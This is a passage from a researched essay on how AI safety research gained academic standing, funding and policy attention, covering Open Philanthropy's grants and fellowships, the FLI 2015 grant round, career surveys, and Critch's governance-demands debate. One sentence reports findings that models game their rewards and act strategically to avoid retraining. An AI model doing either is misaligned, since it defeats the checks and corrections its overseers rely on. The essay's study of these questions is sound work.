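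Dewey argued for conference workshops such as Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild because machine learning academics already met at conferences and a research community could form there. But professors and students organise these workshops, so someone had to interest them in the problems first. Open Philanthropy had tried to do this at its own workshop for grantees and potential grantees. According to Dewey, the academics "quickly jumped on board" and explored ideas close to their earlier work, but from an angle more relevant to alignment.

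One objection is that academic fields take decades to mature, and advanced AI might arrive sooner. Dewey stood by Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and judged his grants by whether they would be useful if it came that soon. He still thought doctoral students were among the best people to fund, because they already had many of the skills, only had to be steered towards the right problems, and had more freedom to explore than established researchers. If alignment turned out to be easy, the world would have a research field it didn't strictly need, and he considered that worst case acceptable.

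Dewey hardly mentioned respectability in his plan, and valued workshops because they bring people together. He also reported that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. This fits the view that many of them had stayed away because they lacked a problem to work on, a supervisor or money, and it is some evidence against stigma being the main obstacle.

### Two centres and a fellowship

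The grants to professors had begun by the time of the talk. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in the field, and would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. Staff forecast a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with about $12 million over five years for more research and student training.

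The second large grant went to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, now called Mila. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years, with a third going to two professors at McGill University. Open Philanthropy's staff understood that many of the most talented people in machine learning spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or companies. If the lab took safety seriously, some of them might stay interested in it after they left. The grant left Bengio free to choose the projects, partly so that students could explore their own ideas.

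The fellowship Dewey had promised began in 2018 and paid for doctoral study directly, so a student's funding no longer depended on a professor's grants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), an advertisement for applicants, offered tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year for up to five years.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1.245 million |
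| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2.325 million |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.0 million |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1.84 million |

The 2021 figure is the number of students profiled in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021), although its text gives the number as four. The programme supported 41 people in total, for about $8.7 million. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022.

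Applications to the fellowship more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, while the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by 73 per cent. Interest in the fellowship therefore probably grew faster than the field of machine learning, even before ChatGPT was released. But five years of funding attracts students whatever the subject, and applications may also have risen because more students had heard of the new fellowship.

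### Where the fellows and students went

No one seems to have published a follow-up of all 41 fellows. The best follow-up would compare them with applicants who were narrowly rejected, since talented students who apply for such a fellowship might have worked on safety anyway.

Some fellows became central to the field. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, led "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" as a student and went on to direct the Center for AI Safety. Ethan Perez, from the same class, does safety research at Anthropic, and Adam Gleave, a 2022 fellow, co-founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Noam Brown, whose program Libratus beat top poker professionals, was in the first class and later joined OpenAI to work on reasoning models, which is mainly capabilities research.

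Fellows also helped fill the gap in supervision that Dewey had found. Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was co-supervising Dami Choi, a new fellow at the University of Toronto, by 2020. Her research topic was respectable but only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy described its aim as making neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable.

The Berkeley centre's influence is easier to see. At least four of the eleven fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) had studied under Russell or worked at the centre, some as interns. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records a further $500,000 for interns there. A student in Hong Kong or Zurich could try the subject for a few months at Berkeley before choosing a doctorate.

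David Krueger took his doctorate at Mila and then moved to Cambridge, where he had seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. Two of them were in the 2022 fellowship class. CIFAR's *David Krueger* now lists him as a professor in Montreal who works on "reducing the risk of human extinction" from AI. His path from student to professor and his students' fellowships are much what Dewey hoped for.

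But Krueger didn't need recruiting. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum discussion of the 2017 award, one commenter wrote that Krueger was already running safety meetups at the institute and had helped to interest Bengio in the subject. Another remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited the change to the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar. Two forum comments are weak evidence, but if they are right, a worried student and a conference got Bengio interested before the grant.

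### How people say they entered the field

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports on Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering work meant to benefit the long-term future, including work on AI. Most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, when the early safety papers were appearing. By one measure, organisations received about 40 per cent of the credit, conversations with particular people 30 per cent, written works 15 per cent, and local groups and online forums 10 per cent.

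The most influential written works were by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Respondents had first heard of the ideas at an average age of 20, before most people begin a doctorate. But this survey could easily have missed technical papers. Those percentages cover only specific people and a prepared list of 34 influences, chosen from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and neighbouring circles. If a respondent named a NIPS paper in a free answer, it would have gone uncategorised.

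A second survey, in 2023, was a fairer test of papers' influence. It asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. Asya Bergal, who had advertised the fellowship and by then funded training and outreach, describes the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
| --- | --- |
| University groups | 25% |
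| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Redwood Research, a safety organisation | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 2% |

No machine learning paper or conference appears in the published results, which include influences named by as few as five people. If conference papers had been a major way into this community, at least one should have made the list. Individual papers might still have helped a few people each, and some respondents might have credited a reading group rather than the papers it discussed.

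A more serious problem is that the funder chose whom to ask and mostly knew people from its own circles. The survey would have missed an academic who read a reward-learning paper, started working on the subject and never met anyone from effective altruism. Since most of the recent growth in safety papers comes from researchers without visible links to dedicated organisations, there could be many such academics. The surveys are good evidence of how the committed community recruited its members, but not of how the rest of machine learning became interested.

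Bergal's post also summarises eight careers, and none of the summaries mentions a conference paper. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, began a doctorate, paused it to join MATS, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He became worried before he acquired the skills, whereas recruitment through publishable topics relies on the reverse order. The eight careers are not a random sample, because Bergal was using them to argue for the kind of programme that appears in them.

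Companies were another route into the field. OpenAI ranked in the second tier of influences in the 2020 survey, partly because its own employees rated it highly. A company job provides a supervisor, computers and a salary together, which a doctoral student has to arrange separately.

### Short programmes and the size of the field

Dedicated organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and related matters. These figures leave out many academics. For example, they include only ten people at Russell's centre, where a member put the number of technical researchers at 18.

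People now usually enter the field through a research fellowship lasting a few months. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish one in 2026, around fifty times as many as the doctoral fellowship supported in five years. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on safety. *Where do AI safety fellows go* found a similar rate across several programmes, and found that most of those who stayed in the field worked at non-profits. It relied on people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all fellows, and those who left the field may be less likely to list one.

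In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave concedes that most safety jobs don't require a doctorate, and that someone who wants to run experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a good team. He recommends a doctorate to people who want to lead research. He recalls that others in the safety community were often surprised that he was doing one.

In 2026 the field lacks those research leaders. Organisations can find plenty of promising juniors but not enough experienced people to supervise them, and a three-month programme cannot provide that experience. A student who started a doctorate in 2018 could now have it. So Dewey's bet on doctoral students looks better than the surveys suggest, even though it reached very few people.

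Universities no longer have trouble finding students interested in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra calling safety a "super, super hot topic". She and Krueger recalled that until quite recently, most academics thought alignment was fringe or that its advocates were like people recruiting for a religion. The article links the change to the spread of the idea of transformative AI. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* had predicted an influx for a similar reason. It argued that public interest in AI would make many people want to help, and that most of those who wanted to do research would already be at universities. If that is what happened, the newcomers came because of public interest in AI rather than the early papers, though those papers gave them something to build on.

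### Whether a publishable topic attracts the right people

The plan assumes that people who join the field because safety problems are publishable will end up working on catastrophic risk. To select for this, the fellowship sought students who wanted AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" to be central to their research. But a student could fit that description while working on fairness or on building larger models.

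*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) describes Aidan Gomez's research as new ways of scaling neural networks "towards trillions of parameters", and his view of AI's risks as "humanist". He then co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models. In June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reported Gomez's view that the whole discussion was an "absurd use of our time". Gomez had not necessarily misled anyone, because the fellowship's selection criteria never required him to believe in the danger.

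People with shallow motives may also be the first to leave when another topic offers more papers or a higher salary, and they could use what they have learned about training models to make models more capable. In the LinkedIn data on short fellowships, about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. That share is small, but those programmes mostly select people who already care about the risk, so it would probably be larger among people who came for the publications.

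But interest in safety can also grow with the work. Somebody who spends years on reward hacking learns how hard it is to specify a goal and acquires the skills to do something about it. The fellowship's biographies offer a little support for this. At least six of the eleven biographies from 2022 mentioned aligning AI with human values or intentions, compared with none of the seven from 2018. But these were different students, so the increase shows that the applicants or the selection had changed, not that anyone's interest had grown. Five of the 2022 fellows also received half their funding from the Future of Life Institute, and "alignment" had become a common term in machine learning by then. None of the 41 biographies mentions extinction or catastrophe.

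Bergal's career stories include better examples of growing interest. One student, Adam, joined a reading group at Harvard, liked the people and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he became convinced that the problem was urgent, and he now works at Redwood Research. Another interviewee became interested after arguing with friends who worried about AI. Both spent time with people who talked openly about the danger, and neither became more concerned simply by working on a technical problem. A student who studies reward hacking in an ordinary department may never spend time with such people.

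Open Philanthropy seems to have understood that it couldn't rely on a publishable topic to persuade researchers. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, and Dewey favoured grants based on long conversations with professors because the problems he cared about were unusual and hard to explain.

For some purposes a researcher's motive doesn't matter, since a method that makes models safer works whoever invented it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* makes a similar case for whole fields, arguing that the dedicated safety community is small even beside a single academic subfield and that ordinary research on reliability overlaps with what advanced systems will need. One commenter accepted some overlap but expected most of the neighbouring areas listed to matter little for aligning an AGI. Motives matter more on that view, because a researcher who doesn't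 care about catastrophe has no particular reason to pick the few problems relevant to it.

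## Attracting and directing research funding

Funders of safety research have to decide which problems are relevant, but most people rich enough to fund it can't judge a machine learning paper. Peer-reviewed papers could help them.

Papers in mainstream venues could persuade donors to fund AI safety research. A donor who hears that AI might cause a catastrophe will probably wonder why so few experts are working on it. If NIPS has accepted several papers on the subject, the donor can see that some experts are working on it, worries less about looking foolish, and has particular researchers to support.

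Papers could also help a donor who has already decided to give. A donor who can't tell which of ten proposals are sound can favour applicants whose earlier work passed peer review. One acceptance is weak evidence, given how often the two NIPS committees disagreed in 2014, but several are better. This approach works as long as reviewers are better than the donor at recognising good research, even if a narrow result adds no credibility to the claim about catastrophe.

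### The 2015 grant programme

The Future of Life Institute ran the first large test of both ideas. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published its open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* attributes the gift to the number of prominent signatories. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said, adding that he agreed with them.

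Musk came closer than any other donor to describing the first mechanism. But the researchers had signed a letter, and the well-known safety papers did not appear until at least a year later. Musk had also been warning about AI in public since 2014, so he was already worried, and the letter may have prompted him to donate. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to the institute in 2016, it credited the institute with bringing "attention and credibility" to the risks, and cited the conference and the letter.

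The Future of Life Institute set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), experts would review the proposals confidentially, much as they do for the main American science agencies. Applicants for an ordinary project first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal of up to 15 pages and suggested three referees, and a panel of scientists then ranked the proposals.

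Applicants had to send a full list of publications, but none of their earlier work had to be about safety, because the institute wanted to attract people new to the subject. Reviewers could therefore judge an applicant's competence from a record in ordinary machine learning and the project's relevance from the written proposal. Requiring a track record of safety papers would have made little sense in 2015, when hardly anybody had one.

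The Future of Life Institute (2015) received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, and invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to submit full proposals. On 1 July, the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in funding over three years (*And the winners are…*, 2015). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and by either total the grants covered only around 7 per cent of the money requested.

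Three hundred teams applied at short notice to work on an unusual subject, before any leading conference had made it respectable, which is good evidence that lack of money was holding researchers back. But many of them may simply have wanted a grant, and the call was broad enough to include labour markets and autonomous weapons. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy. Others went to Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, for systems that detect when a task is beyond their competence, and to a MIRI researcher working on superintelligence. A donor who relied only on conference acceptances would probably have found Dietterich and missed the other two.

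Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisors, read first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. The institute had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, so any short project would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant helped with this, and its staff persuaded a number of applicants to extend their projects.

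By April 2017, the institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The funding came first and paid for the papers, whereas under the credibility rationale papers are supposed to attract funding.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't judge

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel, which it thought had judged proposals on quality without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety community. It had good reason to want someone else to judge them, because its staff had personal and professional ties to applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that one applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff, that five had ties to an Oxford institute where an Open Philanthropy analyst had worked, and that MIRI's director shared a house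 with two other analysts. Using a panel of scientists gave outsiders some reason to believe that the winners had earned their grants.

The panel was not entirely separate from the funder, though, because Amodei sat on it. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and the staff believed that none of them would have done so without him. Four of the ten were among the 37 winners. If the staff were right, more than a tenth of the winning proposals depended on one expert's presence. They took the four successes as a sign that he had helped, which is reasonable, since the full panel could have rejected those proposals and did reject at least four others.

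Open Philanthropy also reviewed about eight projects that had been below the cut-off before it offered funding. Based on their first-year reports, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests the panel still had worthwhile projects to fund beyond $6 million, though eight progress reports written by the grantees themselves are weak evidence.

Expert review was less helpful for judging relevance to AI safety. By 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers did the same work they would have done anyway. As with the workshop prizes of 2022, a researcher could add a paragraph about advanced AI to work already under way. If the method was sound, the grant panel and later the NIPS reviewers could approve it without asking whether the money had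 changed what the researcher did.

The Future of Life Institute's second funding round, in 2018, may have been partly a response to this. The institute kept the expert reviewers but restricted the subject to artificial general intelligence, and it consulted other organisations to draw up a list of fairly specific problems. Someone already concerned about catastrophic risk had to choose those problems before reviewers could usefully rank the proposals.

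The small size of the grants caused a different distortion. Finalists heard that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, a small sum for a 15-page proposal. Many of the three-year projects ended up with about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy thought a single graduate student would cost. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why the winners included too few projects in deep learning, the branch of the field that later produced modern language models.

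### How Open Philanthropy judged research

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than the institute, and it did not rely heavily on conferences to judge which research was good. Holden Karnofsky explained its method at an event in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). He and Cari Tuna, who was giving away a fortune with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, approved every grant. He described them both as non-experts, so they hired a programme officer for each subject and questioned that person closely. Half of an officer's spending had to go to grants that Karnofsky and Tuna found convincing, and another 40 per cent to grants they could imagine finding convincing if they knew more. The remaining 10 per cent could go to grants that made no sense to them.

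For AI, Karnofsky wanted to track how many people were working on safety and "how many papers will come out that we think are good". Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, "the people we trust most", judged which papers were good. His example of good work was the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, whose main authors were those same advisors. NIPS would not present the paper until December, so the conference's reviewers had played no part in his opinion.

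Karnofsky did not wait for the reviewers because he wanted to make risky grants, most of which might fail as long as a few succeeded enormously. He thought the best opportunities were ones that other people were not yet ready to see. A reviewer's approval is most useful to a donor who wants to avoid embarrassment, but it arrives late for one trying to get ahead of expert opinion. However, trusted advisors may share the same blind spots, and a non-expert donor has no easy way to find out.

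Karnofsky also doubted that academia held most of the prestige. He said that there was a playbook for building an academic field, but that many of the best people, the best jobs and the most cultural influence were in industry, and "we can't make a grant to Google Brain". Open Philanthropy did make a very large grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, partly to gain a say in how the organisation developed. If Karnofsky was right about prestige, funding a lab like OpenAI was a more direct way to change the field's attitudes than paying for conference papers.

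### Whether public money followed

One hope was that once safety research became respectable, the public agencies that pay for most university research would fund it too. A few million dollars from a private donor could then lead to much more public funding. In 2015 this still seemed distant. The Future of Life Institute warned in its call for grant proposals that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, or for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The institute wanted to fund work that was too speculative or too far from the mainstream for those agencies.

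There were signs of change in public funding within two years. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell had argued for wording similar to the institute's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. An NSF programme director had contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on public funders than the staff had thought. They also wondered whether publicity about the grants had contributed to a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. A military agency also has plenty of ordinary reasons to want systems its staff can understand.

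In the NSF case, respectability did bring in public attention, but that respectability came from a letter and from a professor who had co-written the field's standard textbook, not from safety papers at NIPS.

In 2023 the NSF ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. The NSF would presumably have turned the money down if it had thought the subject disreputable, so the programme suggests that the field had gained some standing. But it does not show an independent public judgment that safety research deserved the money, because the philanthropy that most wanted the research was helping to pay for it. Such an arrangement is attractive to Open Philanthropy because academics apply to a familiar agency and win a grant their departments recognise.

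Britain went further by setting up what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with contributions from government, companies and philanthropies, funds research on keeping advanced systems under control. The government created the institute in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when ministers were worried about what the newest models could do, so it is hard to give conference papers from 2017 much of the credit. However, the Alignment Project would have had far fewer people to fund if nobody had worked on the subject in the intervening years.

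By 2026, most of the safety work at the main conferences came from outside the dedicated safety organisations, so companies, universities and ordinary research grants were presumably paying for much of it. In a sense this fulfilled the hope of attracting funding, but funders who were supporting research on language models in general didn't need to form a view about catastrophic risk.

### The reasons funders gave

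Open Philanthropy cared what scientists thought, and when it first looked into catastrophic risks, its staff concentrated on finding out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments about AI. But in its 2015 overview, Open Philanthropy saw the open letter as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories had thought about it. If they really supported research on losing control of advanced systems, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they had signed without thinking, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. This reasoning makes some sense, but a funder who follows it doesn't need the experts' endorsement before giving.

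By 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, who had made the case for journal papers in 2011, was working at Open Philanthropy. In Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, he explained that Open Philanthropy chose causes based on their importance, how much difference money could make, and how little attention other funders paid them. The last criterion weakens the argument for seeking credibility to attract funding, because a subject that has become respectable and attracted other donors is a weaker candidate by that standard.

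Academic standing was a more prominent goal of Open Philanthropy's funding. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy listed "increasing the perceived legitimacy" of safety research among the likely benefits of the 2015 programme, but admitted that it didn't know how large the benefit was.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen later listed what had changed since the early grants. AI had advanced quickly and become important in the rivalry between the United States and China. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, along with the heads of leading companies, now took the worst risks seriously. Researchers had also observed models gaming their rewards and acting strategically to avoid retraining. The scientists' endorsements fit the credibility rationale, at least loosely. The experiments support the direct rationale because they persuade through their findings, which a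 preprint could have reported just as well.

Karnofsky warned in 2017 against expecting a neat answer about what makes a field grow. Muehlhauser had studied philanthropists' earlier attempts to build academic fields. In the successful cases, the philanthropists had usually funded everything that might work, so nobody could tell which efforts had made the field grow.

### Dependence on one philanthropy

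Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million to work on AI risks by March 2019, which according to Inside Philanthropy potentially made it the largest funder of AI oversight. About half of that was a $55 million grant for a policy centre at Georgetown University. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, nearly six times what the 2015 programme had awarded over three years. By comparison, Berger and Oehlsen put investment in AI data centres at more than $200 billion in 2024, about 5,000 times that $40 million. AI companies also spend money on their own safety researchers, but academics can't apply for it.

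One philanthropy has mattered far more than any other to academics who want to study catastrophic risk specifically. This weakens the credibility that the papers were supposed to provide. If five university groups separately report that models deceive their operators, their agreement would ordinarily be much stronger evidence than a single report. But a sceptic who learns that the same foundation funded all five, and that it already believed in the danger, may count their findings as closer to one report than five.

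During the 2015 programme, the Future of Life Institute was both Open Philanthropy's partner and an applicant for its funding. The institute's poll of its reviewers had led Open Philanthropy's staff to expect significantly more very strong first-round proposals than they found when they read them. The staff attributed some of their communication problems to the institute's dual role, which gave it an incentive to present the programme favourably. A research group that hopes for another grant has a similar incentive.

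Berger and Oehlsen reply that they deliberately fund people who disagree with them and with one another. They supported both the researchers who found that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and the RAND researchers who found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. They also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their views. These examples are good evidence that grantees can reach unwelcome conclusions. The worry about which questions get asked remains, because both studies of biological weapons addressed a question the funder already considered important.

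These researchers also share more than funding. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe an elite-led movement that is close to its major donors and has roots in a few online and philosophical communities. They quote a criticism of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". If the people who propose the research, advise the funder and carry out the work all learned to think about AI in the same places, they may agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, even without pressure from anyone.

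Main-track review is more valuable here than it would be in a field with many funders. Most NeurIPS reviewers do not depend on Open Philanthropy and have no stake in whether its worries are justified, so their approval is an independent check on the work it funds. They can catch a bad experiment, though not a skewed choice of topics. Workshops offer less of this protection. For example, Jacob Steinhardt, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, ran a workshop at ICML in 2016 that the 2015 programme helped to pay for, and Open Philanthropy later judged that the workshop had been good for the field.

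## Earning the trust of policymakers

Government officials are usually no better than donors at judging a machine learning paper, and they have more to lose by backing a claim that experts find ridiculous. People who hoped safety papers would influence governments had two mechanisms in mind. In the first, officials follow the experts. An official can't tell whether a reward-hacking experiment says anything about advanced AI, but can find out what the field's conferences accept and what its professional bodies think. This mechanism needs carry-over, because an official who hears that NIPS accepted a paper on reward hacking learns nothing about extinction unless experts connect the two.

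The second mechanism comes from *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who had worked at MIRI, thought technical research could help mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". Under this mechanism, officials act because a technique works, regardless of what experts think about catastrophe.

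### Critch's governance demands

A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Critch's examples include demands that AI be fair and that it not lead to human extinction. Legislators seldom pass a rule that looks impossible to obey. If the necessary techniques need ten more years of research, large companies can easily claim, sincerely or not, that nobody could comply. That claim is harder to make if the techniques are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. Researchers can therefore prepare for a law before anyone proposes it by guessing which demand is coming and publishing the beginnings of a solution. A company that meets the demand voluntarily has a similar effect, because its competitors can no longer say it can't be done.

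Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from deceiving people into thinking they are human, a demand that Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised in a comment on the post. The companies reply that they can't promise what a language model will say because it can produce almost any sentence. A research group then collects conversations in which people ask whether they are talking to a person, trains a model to answer truthfully, and tests it on new conversations. Say the false answers fall from 300 in 10,000 to 3. The companies now have to argue about the cost of complying rather than whether they can comply, though the legislature still has to decide whether 3 is acceptable and who should do the testing.

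Peer review would give the legislature some assurance that the figure of 3 was right. An independent laboratory that repeated the test would give it more, and so would a company already selling the improved model. Nobody in the example needs to fear a catastrophe or respect those who do. The mechanism is closer to the direct rationale than to the credibility rationale, because it depends on the result. Critch also wanted researchers to raise confidence in a demand only through solutions they described truthfully, even if exaggeration would make the demand look more legitimate.

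Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that missing techniques were holding regulation back. Makers of diagnostic equipment already have to document every step of development, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. Governments could impose the same duties on AI companies without any new research. In the chatbot example, the legislature could require a label on the screen. California has had a law of this kind since 2019, covering bots that try to sell things or influence votes. But a label does not stop the model from denying that it is a bot when somebody asks, so research still matters for rules about how the system behaves. Another reader asked Critch for fuller examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay, and got no reply in the thread.

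Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. Interpretability and accountability got 8, fairness got 6, and avoiding side effects got 4. Robustness to changed conditions and learning from human preferences got 1 each, because companies need both in order to sell their products and would fund the work anyway. Those low scores are harsh on the early safety papers, since robustness was among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and learning from human preferences was the subject of the 2017 NIPS paper. Shah replied that these two areas were among the best ways of meeting governance demands. To satisfy a vague rule, a developer must first convey to the system which behaviour counts as obeying it, and then make sure the behaviour holds up in unfamiliar situations.

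### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who had worked on both of those papers, also disagreed with the low scores. On robustness, he thought Critch was assuming that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If that level is 99 per cent, research gets them there sooner but doesn't make the released product more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a product needs a combined score of 10, and without the research would have gone on sale with 5 for reliability and 5 for speed. If research raises its reliability to 7, the company can release it with a speed of 3, and the public gets a slower but more reliable system. Critch confirmed the assumption and defended it, though like Christiano he offered no data. He thought reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that he could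 treat it as roughly the only factor.

Christiano's second objection was to Critch's claim that alignment as a whole is generally unhelpful to existential safety. Critch saw two uses for alignment. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI's effects on the world, or it could help build powerful systems that would make the world safer, though the second sounded to him too much like taking over the world. Christiano pointed to a simpler benefit, which is that fewer systems will competently pursue things nobody wants if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. Another commenter, Nisan, fitted this into Critch's own framework, suggesting that better alignment techniques could legitimise demanding that companies not sell products that do what "literally no one wants".

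They disagreed most about what happens once each system does what its user intends. Christiano expected existing institutions to adapt, since firms and governments could use the same techniques and AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. He agreed that better institutions were important but doubted computer scientists were the right people to design them. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everybody's individual power does not make society healthier and might speed up its destruction. He wanted systems to be transparent and visibly fair from the start, because otherwise people would fight over what the systems were doing and for whom. By then he thought such problems were more likely to cause human extinction than a system that disobeyed its makers.

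If Christiano is right, the problems in the early papers were well chosen, for reasons that have little to do with governments. Researchers who want to help governments should instead work on explaining and auditing systems if Critch is right, and much of what the conferences accepted as safety research was irrelevant to that goal.

Daniel Filan pointed out that a technique does harm if it makes a bad demand feasible. Established companies can capture a regulator and use it to keep out competitors, and uninformed officials can forbid harmless activities. Critch agreed with Filan that researchers should concentrate on demands that deserve support, but he put more value on getting started. He thought Europe's data protection law was worthwhile mainly because it established that the public could have a say in what technology companies do with data.

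### Two official documents, 2016 and 2017

The US government began to pay serious attention to AI in 2016, as the early safety papers were appearing. The White House held four workshops, one of them on safety and control, and asked the public for advice. In October it published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in which the National Science and Technology Council set priorities for federally funded research. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and a footnote in that section gives four examples of relevant work.

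| Work | Form in which the plan cites it |
| --- | --- |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Preprint |
| "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Preprint |
| "Rise of Concerns about AI", by Dietterich and Eric Horvitz | *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists |
| "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk" | *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal |

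None of the four comes from NIPS, ICML or ICLR, partly because of timing. A government subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June 2016, and Amodei and colleagues posted their preprint about a week later. NIPS met that December, two months after the plan came out, so if they had held the paper for the conference, it would have appeared too late for the plan.

The plan also warns that AI systems may eventually rewrite their own software, and calls for research on confining systems during evaluation, inferring people's values, and designing goals that provably survive self-modification. These topics came from Bostrom and MIRI, and mainstream conferences had published very little on them. Personal contact may have mattered more than any paper. Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the plan and headed the intelligence agencies' research arm, had published an article in 2007 on reducing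 the risk of human extinction. He later became the first director of the Georgetown policy centre that Open Philanthropy funded.

The White House was much less receptive on policy. A companion document, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. But according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), it also concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". The officials agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and they thought the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

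The first mechanism worked here, but the result was unwelcome to the people who were worried about AI. In MIRI's selection from the public responses to the government, the main American AI society wanted a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, but added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts". X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed the five topics in "Concrete Problems" as the right technical challenges for making better products. The paper had evidently made the research respectable to people who would not have endorsed the fear behind it.

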